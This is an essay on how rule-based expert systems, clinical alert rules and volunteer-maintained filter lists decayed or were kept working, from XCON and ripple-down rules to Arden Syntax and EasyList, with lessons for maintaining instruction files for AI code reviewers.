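By 1986, XCON had processed 80,000 orders with 95–98% accuracy and was saving Digital an estimated $25 million a year, according to Middlesex University's *Configuration with R1/XCon (1978)*. According to the same page, the system needed expensive rewriting to restore its operation. *Expert systems for configuration at Digital* (Barker and O'Connor, 1989) draws on a decade of experience with what had become a core group of configuration systems.

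If the accuracy figure is right, XCON became much more reliable after 1980 even as its rules became harder to change. Digital paid people to prevent errors, so its users did not see more wrong answers as maintenance became harder. The saving seems to easily justify the expense. Without paid maintainers, the same rate of change could lead to wrong findings instead of higher costs. Skill files in public libraries also tend to grow, although few approach the size of XCON.

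XCON was unusually large. *Expert systems in UK business* found that most installed systems had taken between three person-months and two person-years to build, and that updating them was much easier than maintaining large business programs in COBOL. It also suggested, as an unconfirmed finding, that developers had to design large systems as large from the beginning rather than grow them from small ones. R1 grew from a small prototype, and its repeated rewrites are consistent with that warning. A skill with 20 instructions probably has more in common with the typical British system than with XCON.

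### Why most early systems fell out of use

Retrospectives often give technical reasons for the decline of expert systems. Software Memories' *AI memories*, for instance, lists the difficulty of debugging and maintaining rules, the systems' inability to use large amounts of data, and the mistaken assumption that experts already had the necessary rules in their heads.

In *Early Expert-Systems*, Gill (1995) took a 1987 catalogue of commercial expert systems, tracked down an important subset of them by telephone, and collected detailed information on each. By 1992, most had fallen into disuse or been abandoned, while about a third continued to thrive.

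Managerial problems were the most significant reason many systems were short-lived. Users did not accept the system, the company could not keep its developers, the move from development to maintenance went badly, or the organization's priorities shifted. Failure to meet technical or economic goals did not seem to be the cause.

Respondents to Gill's survey explained over the telephone why a project had ended, and they may have remembered a reorganization more readily than a gradual loss of accuracy. Managerial and technical causes are also hard to separate. Losing a developer does the most harm when nobody else can understand the rules, and Digital's handover took a year partly because the original language was unfamiliar.

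Gill's findings still change the usual story, because they suggest that a system could survive hard-to-maintain rules if the organization had a reason to keep it and people to look after it. XCON addressed a costly problem that came up with every order, and it had a staff whose job was to keep the rules up to date. The reverse also holds, and it matters more for volunteers. A skill can be accurate, clearly written and easy to edit, and still fall out of date when its author changes jobs and nobody takes over.

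## GARVAN-ES1 and ripple-down rules: why experts' rules go wrong, and one repair

Changes in Digital's products caused much of XCON's maintenance work. GARVAN-ES1, an expert system for interpreting thyroid tests, dealt with a far more stable subject, but its maintainers could not finish its rules either. The program ran at the Garvan Institute of Medical Research in Sydney, where it added comments to laboratory reports to help general practitioners manage their patients. According to Richards (2009), in *Two decades of Ripple Down Rules research*, it entered routine use in 1984 and was one of the first four medical expert systems to do so.

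GARVAN-ES1 grew to about 650 rules covering 60 diagnoses and produced some 6,000 interpretations a year. Its maintainers found that there was always one more essential change to make. Menzies (1999), in *Knowledge maintenance*, cites their experience as evidence that a rule base may never stop needing changes, even when its subject is stable.

### Experts justify conclusions instead of explaining them

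Compton and Jansen (1990), in *Diabetes expert systems*, argued that experts who are asked for a rule justify their decision and never report how they reached it. The justification varies with the situation in which they give it. It is accurate and sufficient there, but problems start when a knowledge engineer takes it out of context and stores it as a general rule.

Some of the system's own rules make this easier to see. Gaines and Compton's *Induction of Ripple-Down Rules Applied to Modeling Large Databases* reproduces them with numbers in place of the names of diagnoses. The rules use three measurements. TSH is the hormone that stimulates the thyroid, T3 is one of the hormones the thyroid makes, and FTI estimates how much of another, thyroxine, is available to the body.

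Suppose an expert looks at a patient with low T3 and low FTI and chooses diagnosis 11 "because TSH is high". The expert doesn't mention the low T3 and FTI because anyone looking at the same results could see them. Among patients with those results, high TSH is a good reason for the diagnosis. But some patients on antithyroid drugs have high TSH with high T3 and normal FTI, and they belong under diagnosis 46. A general rule that high TSH means diagnosis 11 would misclassify them.

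Edward Feigenbaum, one of the leaders of the DENDRAL project, called the elicitation problem the "knowledge acquisition bottleneck". According to Richards, the usual causes are that experts are unavailable, unwilling, or unable to put all their relevant knowledge into words. A company can buy more of an expert's time, and a good interviewer can draw out a forgotten step. Compton and Jansen's observation is the most fundamental limit on elicitation because neither remedy helps much if the expert has no complete, context-free rule to give.

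"Never" is a strong claim to base on maintaining one system. A weaker version is easier to accept and fits the other cases. R1's experts supplied many exceptions only after they saw the program make a mistake, and the physicians who advised Clancey often could not justify rules they followed.

Asking experts to imagine more situations in advance doesn't solve the problem. In *Knowledge based systems that have some idea of their limits*, Compton, Preston and colleagues found that experts' answers became rather speculative when the data fell outside their experience. Experts seem to do better when they compare real cases. In *Ripple-Down Rules* (2021), Compton and Kang describe a project in which doctors estimated how likely it was that pathology companies were paying kickbacks to general practitioners. The doctors' estimates were somewhat inconsistent, but became more consistent when they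 had to name a feature that distinguished two cases before judging them differently.

### Correcting a rule without editing it

Compton and Jansen proposed a method called ripple-down rules, which records the context along with the rule. An expert works through real cases with the system and adds a rule only when the system gives a wrong conclusion. The new rule becomes an exception to the rule that produced the error, and the system tests it only when the older rule's conditions hold. In the purest form of the method, nobody edits or deletes a rule.

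For each case, the engine follows these steps:

1. Start with a default conclusion, such as "no thyroid disorder".
2. Test the first rule attached to the default. If its conditions fail, test the next rule in the line.
3. When a rule's conditions hold, adopt its conclusion provisionally, skip the rest of that line, and test the rule's exceptions in the same way.
4. When no further exception holds, report the conclusion of the last rule that did.

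Exactly one rule is therefore responsible for each conclusion. The system also stores the case that prompted each rule, called its cornerstone case. When the expert rejects a conclusion, the software compares the new case with the responsible rule's cornerstone case and lists the differences. The expert builds the new rule's conditions from that list. Saying how two patients differ is a much narrower task than stating a general rule.

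### Three rules worked by hand

Three patients from Gaines and Compton's example show how the method works. Each rule's name combines the number of its cornerstone case with the number of its diagnosis, so rule 2.32 came from patient 2 and gives diagnosis 32.

| | Patient 2 | Patient 25 | Patient 41 |
|---|---|---|---|
| T3 | low | low | low |
| FTI | low | low | low |
| TSH | normal | high | high |
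| Borderline TSH | missing | missing | high |
| Sick | yes | no | yes |
| Ovulatory | no | yes | no |
| Correct diagnosis | 32 | 11 | 15 |

The system starts with the default and rule 2.32, which gives diagnosis 32 if T3 and FTI are both low. Patient 25 meets both conditions, so the system reports 32, but the expert says 11. Unlike patient 2, patient 25 has high TSH, so the expert adds rule 25.11, "TSH is high", as an exception to rule 2.32.

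Patient 41 then arrives. T3 and FTI are low, so rule 2.32 holds. TSH is high, so its exception holds too, and the system reports 11. The correct diagnosis is 15. Compared with patient 25, patient 41 is sick, is not ovulatory, and has a high value in the borderline TSH field. The expert could use one, two or all three of these differences, and chooses sickness alone:

```
DEFAULT: no thyroid disorder
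  2.32   IF T3 is low AND FTI is low   THEN diagnosis 32
    EXCEPT
    25.11  IF TSH is high              THEN diagnosis 11
      EXCEPT
      41.15  IF the patient is sick    THEN diagnosis 15
```

On its own, "if the patient is sick, then diagnosis 15" would be a terrible rule. It would misdiagnose patient 2, who is also sick. But patient 2 has normal TSH, so rule 25.11 fails and the engine never reaches rule 41.15. For patient 25, the engine reaches that rule, but the patient is not sick and keeps diagnosis 11. The expert's short justification works because the system applies it only in the context where the expert gave it.

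If the expert had chosen "T3 is low" as the condition, patient 25 would also have met it, and that patient's diagnosis would have changed from 11 to 15. The expert would then have to narrow the rule, for instance by adding sickness, or accept the change. Accepting it makes sense if the earlier diagnosis now looks wrong. If the earlier diagnosis was right, Gaines and Compton also allow the expert to keep the broad rule and add another that restores the old conclusion.

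This protects old work better than R1's design, in which editing a general rule could disable a special one. A ripple-down exception has an explicit link to its parent, and nobody changes the parent. The protection is incomplete, though, because the software checks a new rule only against stored cases. If the hospital had correctly given diagnosis 11 to other sick patients whose records never prompted a rule, rule 41.15 would change their diagnosis without warning.

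### What the structure costs

Never editing old rules leads to repetition. Richards gives the example of a five-rule system that identifies animals. To make it also report the type of animal, such as "amphibian", its owner has to override all five rules, for a total of ten. A later version of the method allows several independent conclusions per case and needs only eight rules for the same job.

That version makes checking harder, because a new rule may apply to many stored cases instead of just one. In the method Kang, Preston and Compton describe in *Simulated Expert Evaluation of Multiple Classification Ripple Down Rules*, the software shows the expert one stored case at a time, and the expert picks a difference that excludes it. The software then drops every other stored case that the same condition excludes and shows one that remains. In practice, experts usually produced a precise enough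 rule after seeing two or three cases.

Kang and colleagues also tested whether a rule base that grows through corrections, in whatever order cases arrive, ends up worse than one built from all the data at once. They replaced the human expert with a program that chose conditions using a rule base made by machine learning. They ran it on chess endgames, noughts and crosses, and GARVAN-ES1's thyroid data, with the cases in nine random orders. On cases the system had not seen, its error rates were close to those of ordinary machine learning. The main exception was a simulated expert that picked differences at random. The method therefore still needs expertise, although less of it at a time. A simulated expert also never gets tired or changes its mind, so the test leaves out some kinds of human error.

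Gaines and Compton report that rebuilding GARVAN-ES1 with ripple-down rules reduced it to about 550 simpler rules. The rate of adding rules rose from about two a day to ten an hour. Part of that gain probably came from having an existing system to copy, so it overstates what a team starting from nothing could expect.

### PEIRS: two thousand rules without a knowledge engineer

PEIRS was a harder test, because its rules were mostly new and were added while the system was in use. It wrote comments on chemical pathology results at St Vincent's Hospital in Sydney from 1991 to 1995. *Industrial Applications of Ripple-Down Rules*, an appendix to Compton and Kang's book, gives the details. The laboratory issued about 500 reports a day, about 100 of them with comments, which a pathologist checked. A registrar, a doctor training as a specialist, built about 2,000 rules, only about 200 of them before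 routine use began.

According to Kang and colleagues, PEIRS needed a programmer only to set up the data at the beginning. The software decided where each rule went and displayed the differences for the registrar to choose from, so the registrar, unlike XCON's maintainers, did not have to learn a rule language.

PEIRS still had a technical weakness, since it allowed only one conclusion per case. But it ended because the hospital installed a new information system that could not send cases to PEIRS or receive its comments. Gill had found that most early commercial systems also disappeared for reasons other than technical failure.

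### Labwizard: 77 seconds a rule

Members of the PEIRS group and their associates founded Pacific Knowledge Systems, now called Beamtree, to sell the method. The company's main product, Labwizard, lets pathologists write their own rules for laboratory comments after a few days' training.

*Experience with Ripple-Down Rules* (2006), by Compton and three co-authors, reports that one laboratory added over 16,000 rules in 29 months, at an average of 77 seconds each. At that rate, the rules took about 340 hours in total, or 12 hours a month. The system interpreted over 6 million cases in the same period. Staff edited fewer than 1.5% of the reports. The laboratory added more than 6,000 rules a year, about twice the number that Digital's staff changed annually in XCON, although a rule that selects a laboratory comment is probably much simpler than one that helps configure a computer.

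The effort also seems to stay low as a system ages. The appendix describes a rule base that reached 3,000 rules over eight years. Pathologists spent about 28 hours adding rules in the first year and about ten hours or less in each later year. *Experience with long-term knowledge acquisition* (2011), which used the company's activity logs, found that experts could add rules very quickly regardless of the size or age of the rule base, and that they were still adding them after years of use.

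The 77 seconds cover only a small part of the work. Before pathologists open the rule editor, they have usually read the report, decided that the comment is wrong and noticed the feature that makes it wrong. They would do most of that anyway as part of their job. The figure also leaves out the work of connecting Labwizard to a laboratory's information system, which the appendix calls a major issue in any installation. PEIRS ended because it lost this kind of connection.

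The edit rate also doesn't measure the error rate, because a busy pathologist may let a mediocre comment through, and a mistake in an unread report cannot lead to an edit. Together, the company's customer laboratories now issue more than 80% of patient-specific reports without human validation.

Most of this evidence comes from people with an interest in the method. Compton helped invent it and owns a small share of the company. In his 2013 review, *Situated cognition and knowledge acquisition research*, he acknowledged that the research came from "a fairly small sub-community". The appendix notes that in all but one of the industrial uses its authors knew of, a key person promoting the method had already worked with it. One would expect this if the method were useful but hard to appreciate from a description, or if enthusiasm had spread mainly through personal contact. Customers' behaviour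 is better evidence than the published praise. Richards reports that laboratories kept extending their rule bases after the company began to charge for each use.

Laboratory reporting also suits the method unusually well. Each case is a list of named values, so software can easily list the differences between cases. The same specialists see similar cases regularly, and in a system like PEIRS they check the conclusions as they go. The 2011 study did not settle whether experts in other fields would keep adding rules if they had the same tools.

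Even within pathology, experts used the tools very differently. One pathologist's rule base was about nine times as large as another's for the same field. The larger one may have distinguished more kinds of patient, or its author may have preferred narrow rules or more individual comments. The number of rules is a poor measure of how much knowledge a system contains. The difference also suggests that a rule base reflects its author's habits as well as the field, which matters when someone else takes it over.

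### Recognizing an unfamiliar case

Ripple-down rules alone do little to reduce brittleness, because an expert can correct a mistake only after someone notices it. Compton, Preston and colleagues mention the standard, possibly invented, example of a program that diagnoses pregnancy in a man because nobody had given it the rule that only women become pregnant.

The team tried adding a warning. For each sequence of rules, the software recorded the range of values in earlier cases. If a new case followed the same sequence but had a value outside that range, the software flagged it for checking. In an early test, in which the team rebuilt 600 rules of a medical system by hand, the software flagged every case that needed a new rule. It also gave unnecessary warnings in about 40% of cases, but a pathologist who trusted the warnings could still have skipped a large share of the checking.

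Larger tests with simulated experts were less encouraging, and the warnings missed some errors. The software checked each value separately, so it could overlook an unusual combination of ordinary values, such as "male" and "pregnant" in the same patient's record.

A language model is more likely to detect that combination because it has general knowledge. But it has no equivalent record of which cases each instruction has already handled correctly, unless somebody keeps one.

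### Keeping the case with the instruction

A maintainer of review guidance can keep such a record by storing the real work that prompted each instruction, like the Linux kernel developers who tie their guidance to actual patches. After any edit to the guidance, the maintainer can rerun the AI reviewer on the stored cases. For OpenAI's rule about `rawResponseItem`, a suitable cornerstone case would be a change that renames one of those notifications. If a volunteer later tells the reviewer to ignore names in experimental code, the rerun should show that the reviewer now allows the renaming.

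The volunteer then has the same choice as the pathologist. The new instruction can exclude notifications that other programs use, or the project can decide to stop protecting them. Storing harmless changes is also useful, because an instruction that catches every renamed notification may start to flag names that no outside program reads.

Language models lack the strict containment of ripple-down rules, since a new instruction can weaken any older one. The maintainer therefore has to rerun all the stored cases, even those that seem unrelated to the edit, and preferably several times, because the model's answers can vary.

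Comparing cases could also make the instruction easier to write. A colleague could show a maintainer a change that the AI reviewer wrongly approved alongside a similar but harmless one and ask what the difference is, instead of asking for general advice on reviewing notifications. Code changes and scientific papers don't come as lists of named values, so software can't simply print the differences. A language model could suggest some, and Meta has used a model to help draw rules from its compliance experts. The expert still has to choose among the suggestions, because two changes can differ in dozens of ways and perhaps only one explains the expert's decision.

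## Clinical alert rules shared between hospitals

Laboratories that use Labwizard write rules for their own reports. Rules in a public skill library also have to work outside the place where they were written, which is harder to achieve. Hospitals have been trying to share rules this way since the early 1990s. Their record systems check orders and patient data against if-then rules and display a warning, or alert, when a rule's conditions hold. The alert might concern a drug allergy, an interaction between two drugs or an overdue test. Clinicians call this clinical decision support and say that a rule "fires" when it produces an alert.

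### Arden Syntax and the curly braces

Arden Syntax is a standard language for writing clinical alert rules so that hospitals can exchange them. It grew out of alert systems at several American hospitals and research institutes. A standards body published the first version in 1992, and HL7, which sets standards for health data, has maintained it since 1998. According to HL7's *Arden FAQ*, the developers of the original alert systems thought the systems' power came from their medical knowledge, and wanted to make that knowledge portable.

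Each rule is a short file, a "medical logic module", that holds enough knowledge to make one decision. HL7 meant clinicians with little or no programming training to write them. HL7's *The Arden Syntax for Medical Logic Systems* (2014) includes a sample from Columbia-Presbyterian Medical Center that checks for penicillin allergy. In simplified form, with the local parts marked:

```
WHEN     {medication_order where class = penicillin}   <- local
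LOOK UP  {allergy where agent_class = penicillin}      <- local
IF       the lookup finds an allergy
THEN     warn the prescriber and show the allergy
```

The last two lines would make sense in any hospital. The parts in curly braces query one hospital's database, and they can be much harder to read than these. Another Columbia sample, which screens patients for a research study, finds calcium results with the codes `06210519` and `06210669`. Those codes probably wouldn't work in another hospital's system. Because databases and clinical vocabularies differ so much, somebody at each new site has to rewrite the parts in braces. HL7 calls this the "curly braces problem".

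The rewriting takes clinical judgement as well as programming. If the receiving hospital stores some allergies as free text, or lists amoxicillin separately from penicillin, a careless translation would run without errors but miss allergic patients. HL7's definition of a compliant system offers little protection, since it requires only that another institution's module can compile and run after a user changes the braces and makes related adjustments.

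The format also requires documentation, including the author, a specialist, the validation status, the purpose and an explanation. In the penicillin sample, the specialist's name is blank, and the explanation only repeats the rule that the alert appears because the record contains a penicillin allergy. HL7 offers its samples only to demonstrate the syntax, so they are not evidence of what hospitals do, but they show how easily an author can fill in a required field without giving the intended information.

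In July 2013 HL7 listed four vendors whose products supported Arden Syntax. *Executing medical logic modules expressed in ArdenML using Drools* (2011) reports that hospitals had not widely adopted the language after nearly two decades. The explanations it lists include the difficulty of matching rules to local data, the language's complex syntax, the lack of a generally available compiler and the scarcity of decision support of any kind in health care.

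Skills also have local parts, but nothing marks them the way braces in an Arden module marked the parts the next hospital needed to check. In OpenAI's rule for Codex, the instruction to look for changes that break outside programs could suit many projects, but the name `rawResponseItem` is specific to one. A language model may be able to find the equivalent name in a new project, which would make a copied skill easier to adapt than an Arden module.

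### What CDS Connect achieved

Later efforts tried to standardize the data as well as the rules. FHIR, another HL7 standard, gives record systems a common way to represent prescriptions, test results and similar items. Authors can then write rules about those items in Clinical Quality Language (CQL), so in principle less of each rule should need rewriting. For Arden Syntax, standardizing the data was still a proposal in 2022, when *AMIA 2022 Annual Symposium, Washington, D.C*, from the Arden Syntax software vendor Medexter, noted that moving a module between sites still required local changes.

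CDS Connect applied the newer standards in a free public repository, with an authoring tool for people who are not software developers. The US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality (AHRQ) spent about $15.9 million on it from 2016 to 2024, according to its *Patient-Centered Outcomes Research Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Connect*. Health systems and the Veterans Health Administration contributed material. The project also tried out tools for managing cholesterol, diabetes and chronic pain in real settings, including community health centres.

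AHRQ's *CDS Connect Maintenance and Update* (2022) describes a standard process for reviewing everything in the CDS Connect repository and updating it where necessary. By 2024 the actively maintained items intended for clinical use had an annual review.

There is much less evidence that hospitals used the rules. AHRQ's *CDS Connect* (2024) reports 172 new accounts for the authoring tool in the project's eighth year, 45% of them requested for university coursework. It also recommends developing ways to give authors user feedback, usage statistics and measures of impact, so after eight years contributors still had no routine way to learn whether their shared rules were helping anyone.

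The repository and authoring tool went offline on 28 April 2025. Development continues through HL7 as a community edition. Hospitals could keep running rules they had already copied, but could no longer check the original repository for corrected versions.

The CQL and FHIR standards have reached clinical use. *Assessment of 3 standards-based clinical decision support (CDS) tools* (Isabelle, Ip and colleagues, 2025) evaluated tools built on them in an academic hospital's record system. Because the evaluation covered only one record system, it cannot show how much work a second hospital would have to do to adopt the tools.

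### An alert that faded for three years

Even a rule used in only one hospital depends on local data, which can change. Wright, Hickman and colleagues (2016), in *Analysis of clinical decision support system malfunctions*, investigated four failures at Brigham and Women's Hospital in Boston. They had access to the source code, the alert logs and the people who had built the system. They estimated the size of each failure by comparing how often the alert fired with the number they predicted from its normal record, allowing for long-term growth and quieter weekends.

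One of the alerts concerned amiodarone, a drug for irregular heartbeats that commonly causes an underactive thyroid. The hospital wanted patients on the drug to have a thyroid test every year, so the system suggested ordering a test if a patient had taken amiodarone for at least a year and had no result from the past year.

In November 2009 the record system's internal code for amiodarone changed from 40 to 7099, but nobody updated the rule, which kept checking for code 40. Patients already taking the drug kept the old code in their records, so their alerts continued. New patients had the new code, but the rule would not have fired during their first year anyway, so the failure had no visible effect for a year. After that, alerts declined slowly as patients with the old code stopped taking the drug and patients with the new code replaced them.

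Wright found the problem by accident in February 2013, while demonstrating the system to other researchers. The alert failed to appear for several test patients who should have triggered it. The hospital corrected the rule the next day. By then the alert had fired 23,519 times, about 29% less than the expected 33,293. The number of patients affected was probably smaller than the 9,774 missing alerts, because the same alert can fire repeatedly for one patient.

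This complicates the advice to store the case that prompted a rule and rerun it after every change. A test patient created before November 2009 would have carried code 40, so the test would have passed every time. Stored cases can become outdated along with the rule unless they are refreshed from current data.

The team then plotted the firing rates of all 201 active alerts and found another that had stopped.

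| Alert | What went wrong | Estimated effect | How it came to light |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thyroid test for patients on amiodarone | The drug's code changed | 9,774 missing alerts in just over three years | A failed demonstration |
| Lead test for two-year-olds | Someone added two blank conditions to the rule | 176,708 missing alerts in 850 days | A plot of firing rates |
| Reminders across the whole system | A software upgrade | 859,182 extra alerts within days | Immediate complaints |
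| Antiplatelet drugs for heart patients | A drug classification service failed | 69,592 extra alerts in 19 days | Complaints almost at once |

The lead-test rule had acquired conditions on sex and smoking status with no values filled in. These conditions were always false, so the rule could never fire. An engineer had probably opened the wrong rule. The manual change log had no entry for the rule since 2006 and the automatic log was faulty, so Wright and colleagues had to restore old backup tapes to find out what had happened.

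Keeping facts separate from rules made XCON's component data easier to maintain, but the antiplatelet failure shows a drawback. The rule relied on a shared classification of drugs so that nobody would have to maintain a list within the rule. After a server restart, the classification service no longer identified any drug as an antiplatelet. The system then recommended aspirin or a similar drug for patients already taking one. A skill that refers to a shared list of protected names could likewise fail if the list became empty or moved.

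### Why nobody reports a missing alert

Doctors can judge a wrong alert because they see it on the screen. During the faulty upgrade, the record of a healthy two-month-old boy contained reminders to order mammograms and Pap smears, an error no doctor could miss. But when a patient needs a thyroid test and no alert appears, the doctor sees the same screen as if the patient had just been tested. Doctors who remember the test will order it anyway, while those relying on the alert have no reason to notice that it is missing.

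Malfunctions also occurred outside Brigham and Women's. Wright and colleagues surveyed chief medical information officers, the physicians responsible for hospitals' computer systems. Of the 29 who replied, 27 had experienced at least one malfunction, and about two-thirds had one or more a year. The most common means of discovery was user reports, mentioned by 24 respondents, while only nine mentioned ongoing testing. None was totally confident of catching every malfunction before it reached users. The respondents were volunteers from a professional mailing list, so the survey does not give a reliable estimate of how common malfunctions are.

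Wright, Ai and colleagues later gathered a larger collection of 68 cases from 14 American sites, using interviews, an online form and their own analysis of alert data, and classified them in *Clinical decision support alert malfunctions*. The most common causes were mistakes in building a correctly designed rule (14 cases), mistakes in the design itself (11), new codes or terms that nobody had added to the rule (10) and defects in the record software (10). The rule had never worked properly in 37 cases and had broken later in the other 31.

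Rules fired when they should not have in 33 cases and failed to fire when they should have in 18. The collection probably undercounts failures to fire, because users discovered 37 of the 68 malfunctions and users mostly report alerts they can see.

Some failures came from how people managed the rules, not from software. One hospital's staff had to switch on its flu vaccination reminder by hand each year. In two of those years, the reminder never appeared because the person responsible was on leave. The rule already had an owner of record, but it also needed a deputy or an automatic check that the reminder was on.

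### Watching how often rules fire

The best evidence for monitoring comes from failures that users had missed. At one hospital, an outside service that checked imaging orders stopped returning results for four days, and nobody complained. Automated monitoring caught the failure because the rule had gone from over 1,000 alerts a day to none. Reviews of firing data uncovered 17 of the 68 malfunctions in the collection, more than any other method except user reports. Some of these came from the researchers' own search through the logs, so hospitals without such a team might find fewer.

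Monitoring works best when an alert fires often and its firing rate changes suddenly. The amiodarone alert declined so gradually that an automatic threshold might have missed the change for a long time. A rule that was wrong from its first day has no period of correct operation to compare against. Some changes are deliberate, as when staff turn off a seasonal reminder, so a person still has to investigate.

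Wright and colleagues therefore also recommended that someone other than the rule's author test new and existing rules in the live system after every rule change and major upgrade. Circle Informatics' *Best practices for preventing CDS malfunctions* (2018) describes a follow-up in which a panel of experts agreed on 47 practices. The list is an ideal, and not every organization has the staff or money to adopt all of it. The most robust processes require a data warehouse, a central store of data for analysis. These recommendations rest on expert opinion and individual failures, not on comparisons between hospitals that did and did not follow them.

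Maintainers of an AI reviewer could count how often each instruction leads to a finding. For many instructions the count would normally be close to zero because few contributors make the forbidden change, such as renaming a protected notification. A better way to check for rare problems is to regularly give the reviewer a harmless copy of the current code with a forbidden change in it, for example every month, and see whether it flags the change.

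### Alerts that clinicians dismiss

An alert can fire correctly and still have no effect, because clinicians can override it by dismissing it and going ahead with the order. In *Overriding of drug safety alerts in computerized physician order entry*, Van der Sijs, Aarts and colleagues (2006) reviewed 17 papers and found that clinicians overrode between 49% and 96% of drug safety alerts.

Later figures are no better. Nanji, Seger and colleagues (2017) found that over three years, clinicians at a large teaching hospital overrode 73.3% of alerts about allergies, drug interactions and duplicate drugs. *An Evaluation of Drug-Drug Interaction Alerts Produced by Clinical Decision Support Systems* reports an override rate of 92% for 7,098 interaction alerts at another hospital, and concludes that override rates for such alerts have stayed high for 20 years.

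Overriding an alert can be the right decision, because the doctor may already have considered the risk or the alert may be wrong. Poly, Islam and colleagues (2020) therefore set out to review whether overrides were justified, as well as how common they were, in *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry*. In one of the 68 malfunctions, clinicians in an emergency department kept dismissing a suggestion to give insulin, with comments such as "Patient already received insulin". They were right, because the rule missed some earlier doses. Reviews of such comments uncovered five of the malfunctions, so a comment box for override reasons can help maintainers as long as somebody reads the comments.

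Van der Sijs and colleagues blamed much of the problem on alerts that were irrelevant, unclearly worded, or unnecessarily disruptive to work. *The Overriding of Computerized Physician Order Entry (CPOE) Drug Safety Alerts* cites a survey in which physicians spent 49 minutes a day dealing with about 56 alerts.

People who see many useless alerts may stop reading the useful ones, a problem known as alert fatigue. Nasuhara, Sakushima and colleagues (2015), in *Physicians’ responses to computerized drug interaction alerts with password overrides*, warn that too many alerts lead clinicians to override important ones along with trivial ones. *Integrating clinical decision support systems, nursing vigilance, and physician prescribing patterns*, a review from July 2026, describes a study of British hospitals that fits this account. Nurses who received more than 20 alerts a shift reported a greater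 loss of vigilance, and overrode more alerts, than those who received fewer than ten. The study relied partly on the nurses' own reports and compared them at a single point in time, so it cannot show that the alerts were the cause. Busier wards might produce both more alerts and more tired nurses.

An override rate alone is a poor guide to which alerts to remove, because an alert that specialists dismiss every time could still protect the patient of a doctor new to the drug. In *Turning Off Frequently Overridden Drug Alerts*, Van der Sijs, Aarts and colleagues (2008) examined a month of overrides at a hospital and asked 18 physicians and six pharmacists which interaction alerts it could turn off. They found "Limited Opportunities for Doing It Safely", as the paper's subtitle puts it.

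Tiering keeps the alerts but interrupts clinicians only for the more serious ones. Other hospitals have required a written reason for overriding a high-severity alert, or used machine learning to suppress alerts based on each prescriber's past responses. The July 2026 review found that all three approaches had proved feasible in single-site studies, but this falls well short of showing that they reduce harm to patients in general. With learned suppression, if a doctor habitually dismisses a warning that matters, the software could stop showing it, creating another missing alert that nobody would report.

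## EasyList and SpamAssassin: filter rules maintained by volunteers

Hospitals pay people to maintain their alert rules. EasyList, the most popular list of ad-blocking rules, and SpamAssassin, a program that identifies unwanted email, have relied on volunteers for about two decades. Both apply their rules automatically to constantly changing material, and both have opponents who profit when a rule stops working. An EasyList rule stays until a maintainer decides to delete it, whereas SpamAssassin retests many of its rules every night and stops distributing those that do badly.

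### Who decides what EasyList blocks

A browser extension such as Adblock Plus downloads EasyList and checks each page against it. Network rules stop the browser from fetching certain addresses, element rules hide parts of a page, and exception rules override network rules that would block too much. *Who Filters the Filters* (Snyder, Vastel and Livshits, 2018) counted about 71,000 rules, of which 47% were network rules, 44% element rules and 9% exceptions.

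The public contributes to EasyList mainly by reporting problems. Anyone can report a missed ad or a broken page by email, on a forum or on GitHub. The team prefers reports to ready-made rules, according to the README, because it has to inspect the site anyway. A maintainer then decides whether to act. EasyList currently has four maintainers, known as Fanboy, MonztA, Khrin and Yuki2718. When Snyder and colleagues studied the project, its forum had more than 6,000 registered members, but the five most active contributors had made 77% of the changes.

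A company that wants a rule removed has to identify it and explain why it should not apply. The maintainers won't accept the company's word or its stated policy, since both can change. They also rarely make exceptions for anything the list's own policy covers. This strictness suits a list that advertisers would like to weaken, and central control also limits hostile contributions. But the README sets no expiry date or test for a rule that nobody complains about.

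### Errors that users cannot see

In *Errors, Misunderstandings, and Attacks* (2019), Alrizah, Zhu and colleagues compared nine years of forum reports with changes to EasyList. They found 17,968 discussions of missed ads and 5,272 of wrongly blocked content. More than half of the websites with wrongly blocked content had the problem for over a month before anyone reported it. In the cases the researchers could link to a specific change, the editors corrected the error an average of two days after the report.

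When a hospital system fails to raise an alert, nothing on the doctor's screen shows it. With ad blockers, false positives are harder to notice than misses. Users can see an ad that gets through, but if a rule hides a menu or a form, they may assume the page never had one. An AI reviewer is more like the hospital systems, because its false positives appear in the review and the problems it misses do not.

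Reports from the crowd also take work to process. Editors never replied to 29% of the missed-ad discussions, and 63% of the reports they rejected lacked enough detail.

Alrizah and colleagues reproduced 570 cases of wrong blocking from archived pages. In about a third of them, the rule already existed when a website's designer gave harmless content a name or address that happened to match it. A rule that currently matches nothing can therefore cause an error later, which is a reason to remove unused rules even if storing them is no burden.

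### Measuring the dead rules

Snyder and colleagues measured how many EasyList rules had any effect. They chose the 5,000 most popular websites and another 5,000 at random from the rest of the top million. Every day for 74 days in 2018, an automated browser visited each site's front page and up to three pages linked from it. The browser recorded every request without blocking any, and the researchers checked them against that day's EasyList.

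Only 9.84% of the network and exception rules matched at least one request during the period, and about 5% matched one on an average day. The researchers left out element rules, so the well-known figure of 90% unused rules applies to only a little over half of the list.

Some of the unused rules probably worked elsewhere. The crawler did not log in to websites, visited few pages on each and ran from Amazon addresses that some sites block. A rule written for one small website would look unused unless that site was in the sample. Snyder and colleagues also counted every blocked request equally, although one rare request could be far more harmful than a thousand ordinary ads.

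A rule's age was a poor guide to whether it was useful. A rule from 2010 that blocks addresses containing `.com/ads/` matched 748,330 times. Of the 2,202 rules that maintainers added during the study, about 9% matched anything, nearly the same share as among older rules, but those that matched were used about a tenth as often as the older rules that matched. Automatically expiring old rules would have removed some of the best ones on the list.

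Over nine years, maintainers added 124,615 rules and removed 52,146. Half of the removed rules had lasted more than 3.8 years. That figure excludes the rules still on the list, many of which may last much longer.

The surplus rules caused a practical problem on iPhones, where Apple allowed an ad blocker only 50,000 rules and EasyList's network and exception rules used about 40,000 of them. This left little room for the regional lists that people who browse in other languages need. Snyder and colleagues proposed checking the commonly used rules before each request and the rest in the background. If a background rule matched, it would join the common set. In a test on the same 10,000 sites, the roughly 36,000 background rules caught only 138 requests, while the common set caught more than 31,000. Loading skills in stages saves resources in a similar way.

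Simply deleting the rarely used rules worked less well. The shortened list blocked slightly more requests than the full one, which Snyder and colleagues attributed to the loss of exception rules that had kept legitimate content from being blocked.

### Evasion and newer gaps

To find out whether advertisers evaded new rules, the same researchers looked for identical files that appeared at a different address after a rule had blocked the old one. In 1,612 cases the file had moved to another domain, and in 84 it had moved to the website's own domain. In 176 cases the new address no longer included the banner's dimensions, and in 73 it had lost a telltale word such as "ad". Moving one image from `/images/ad/ubex-20.png` to `/images/gen/ubex-20.png` was enough to escape a rule against `/images/ad/`.

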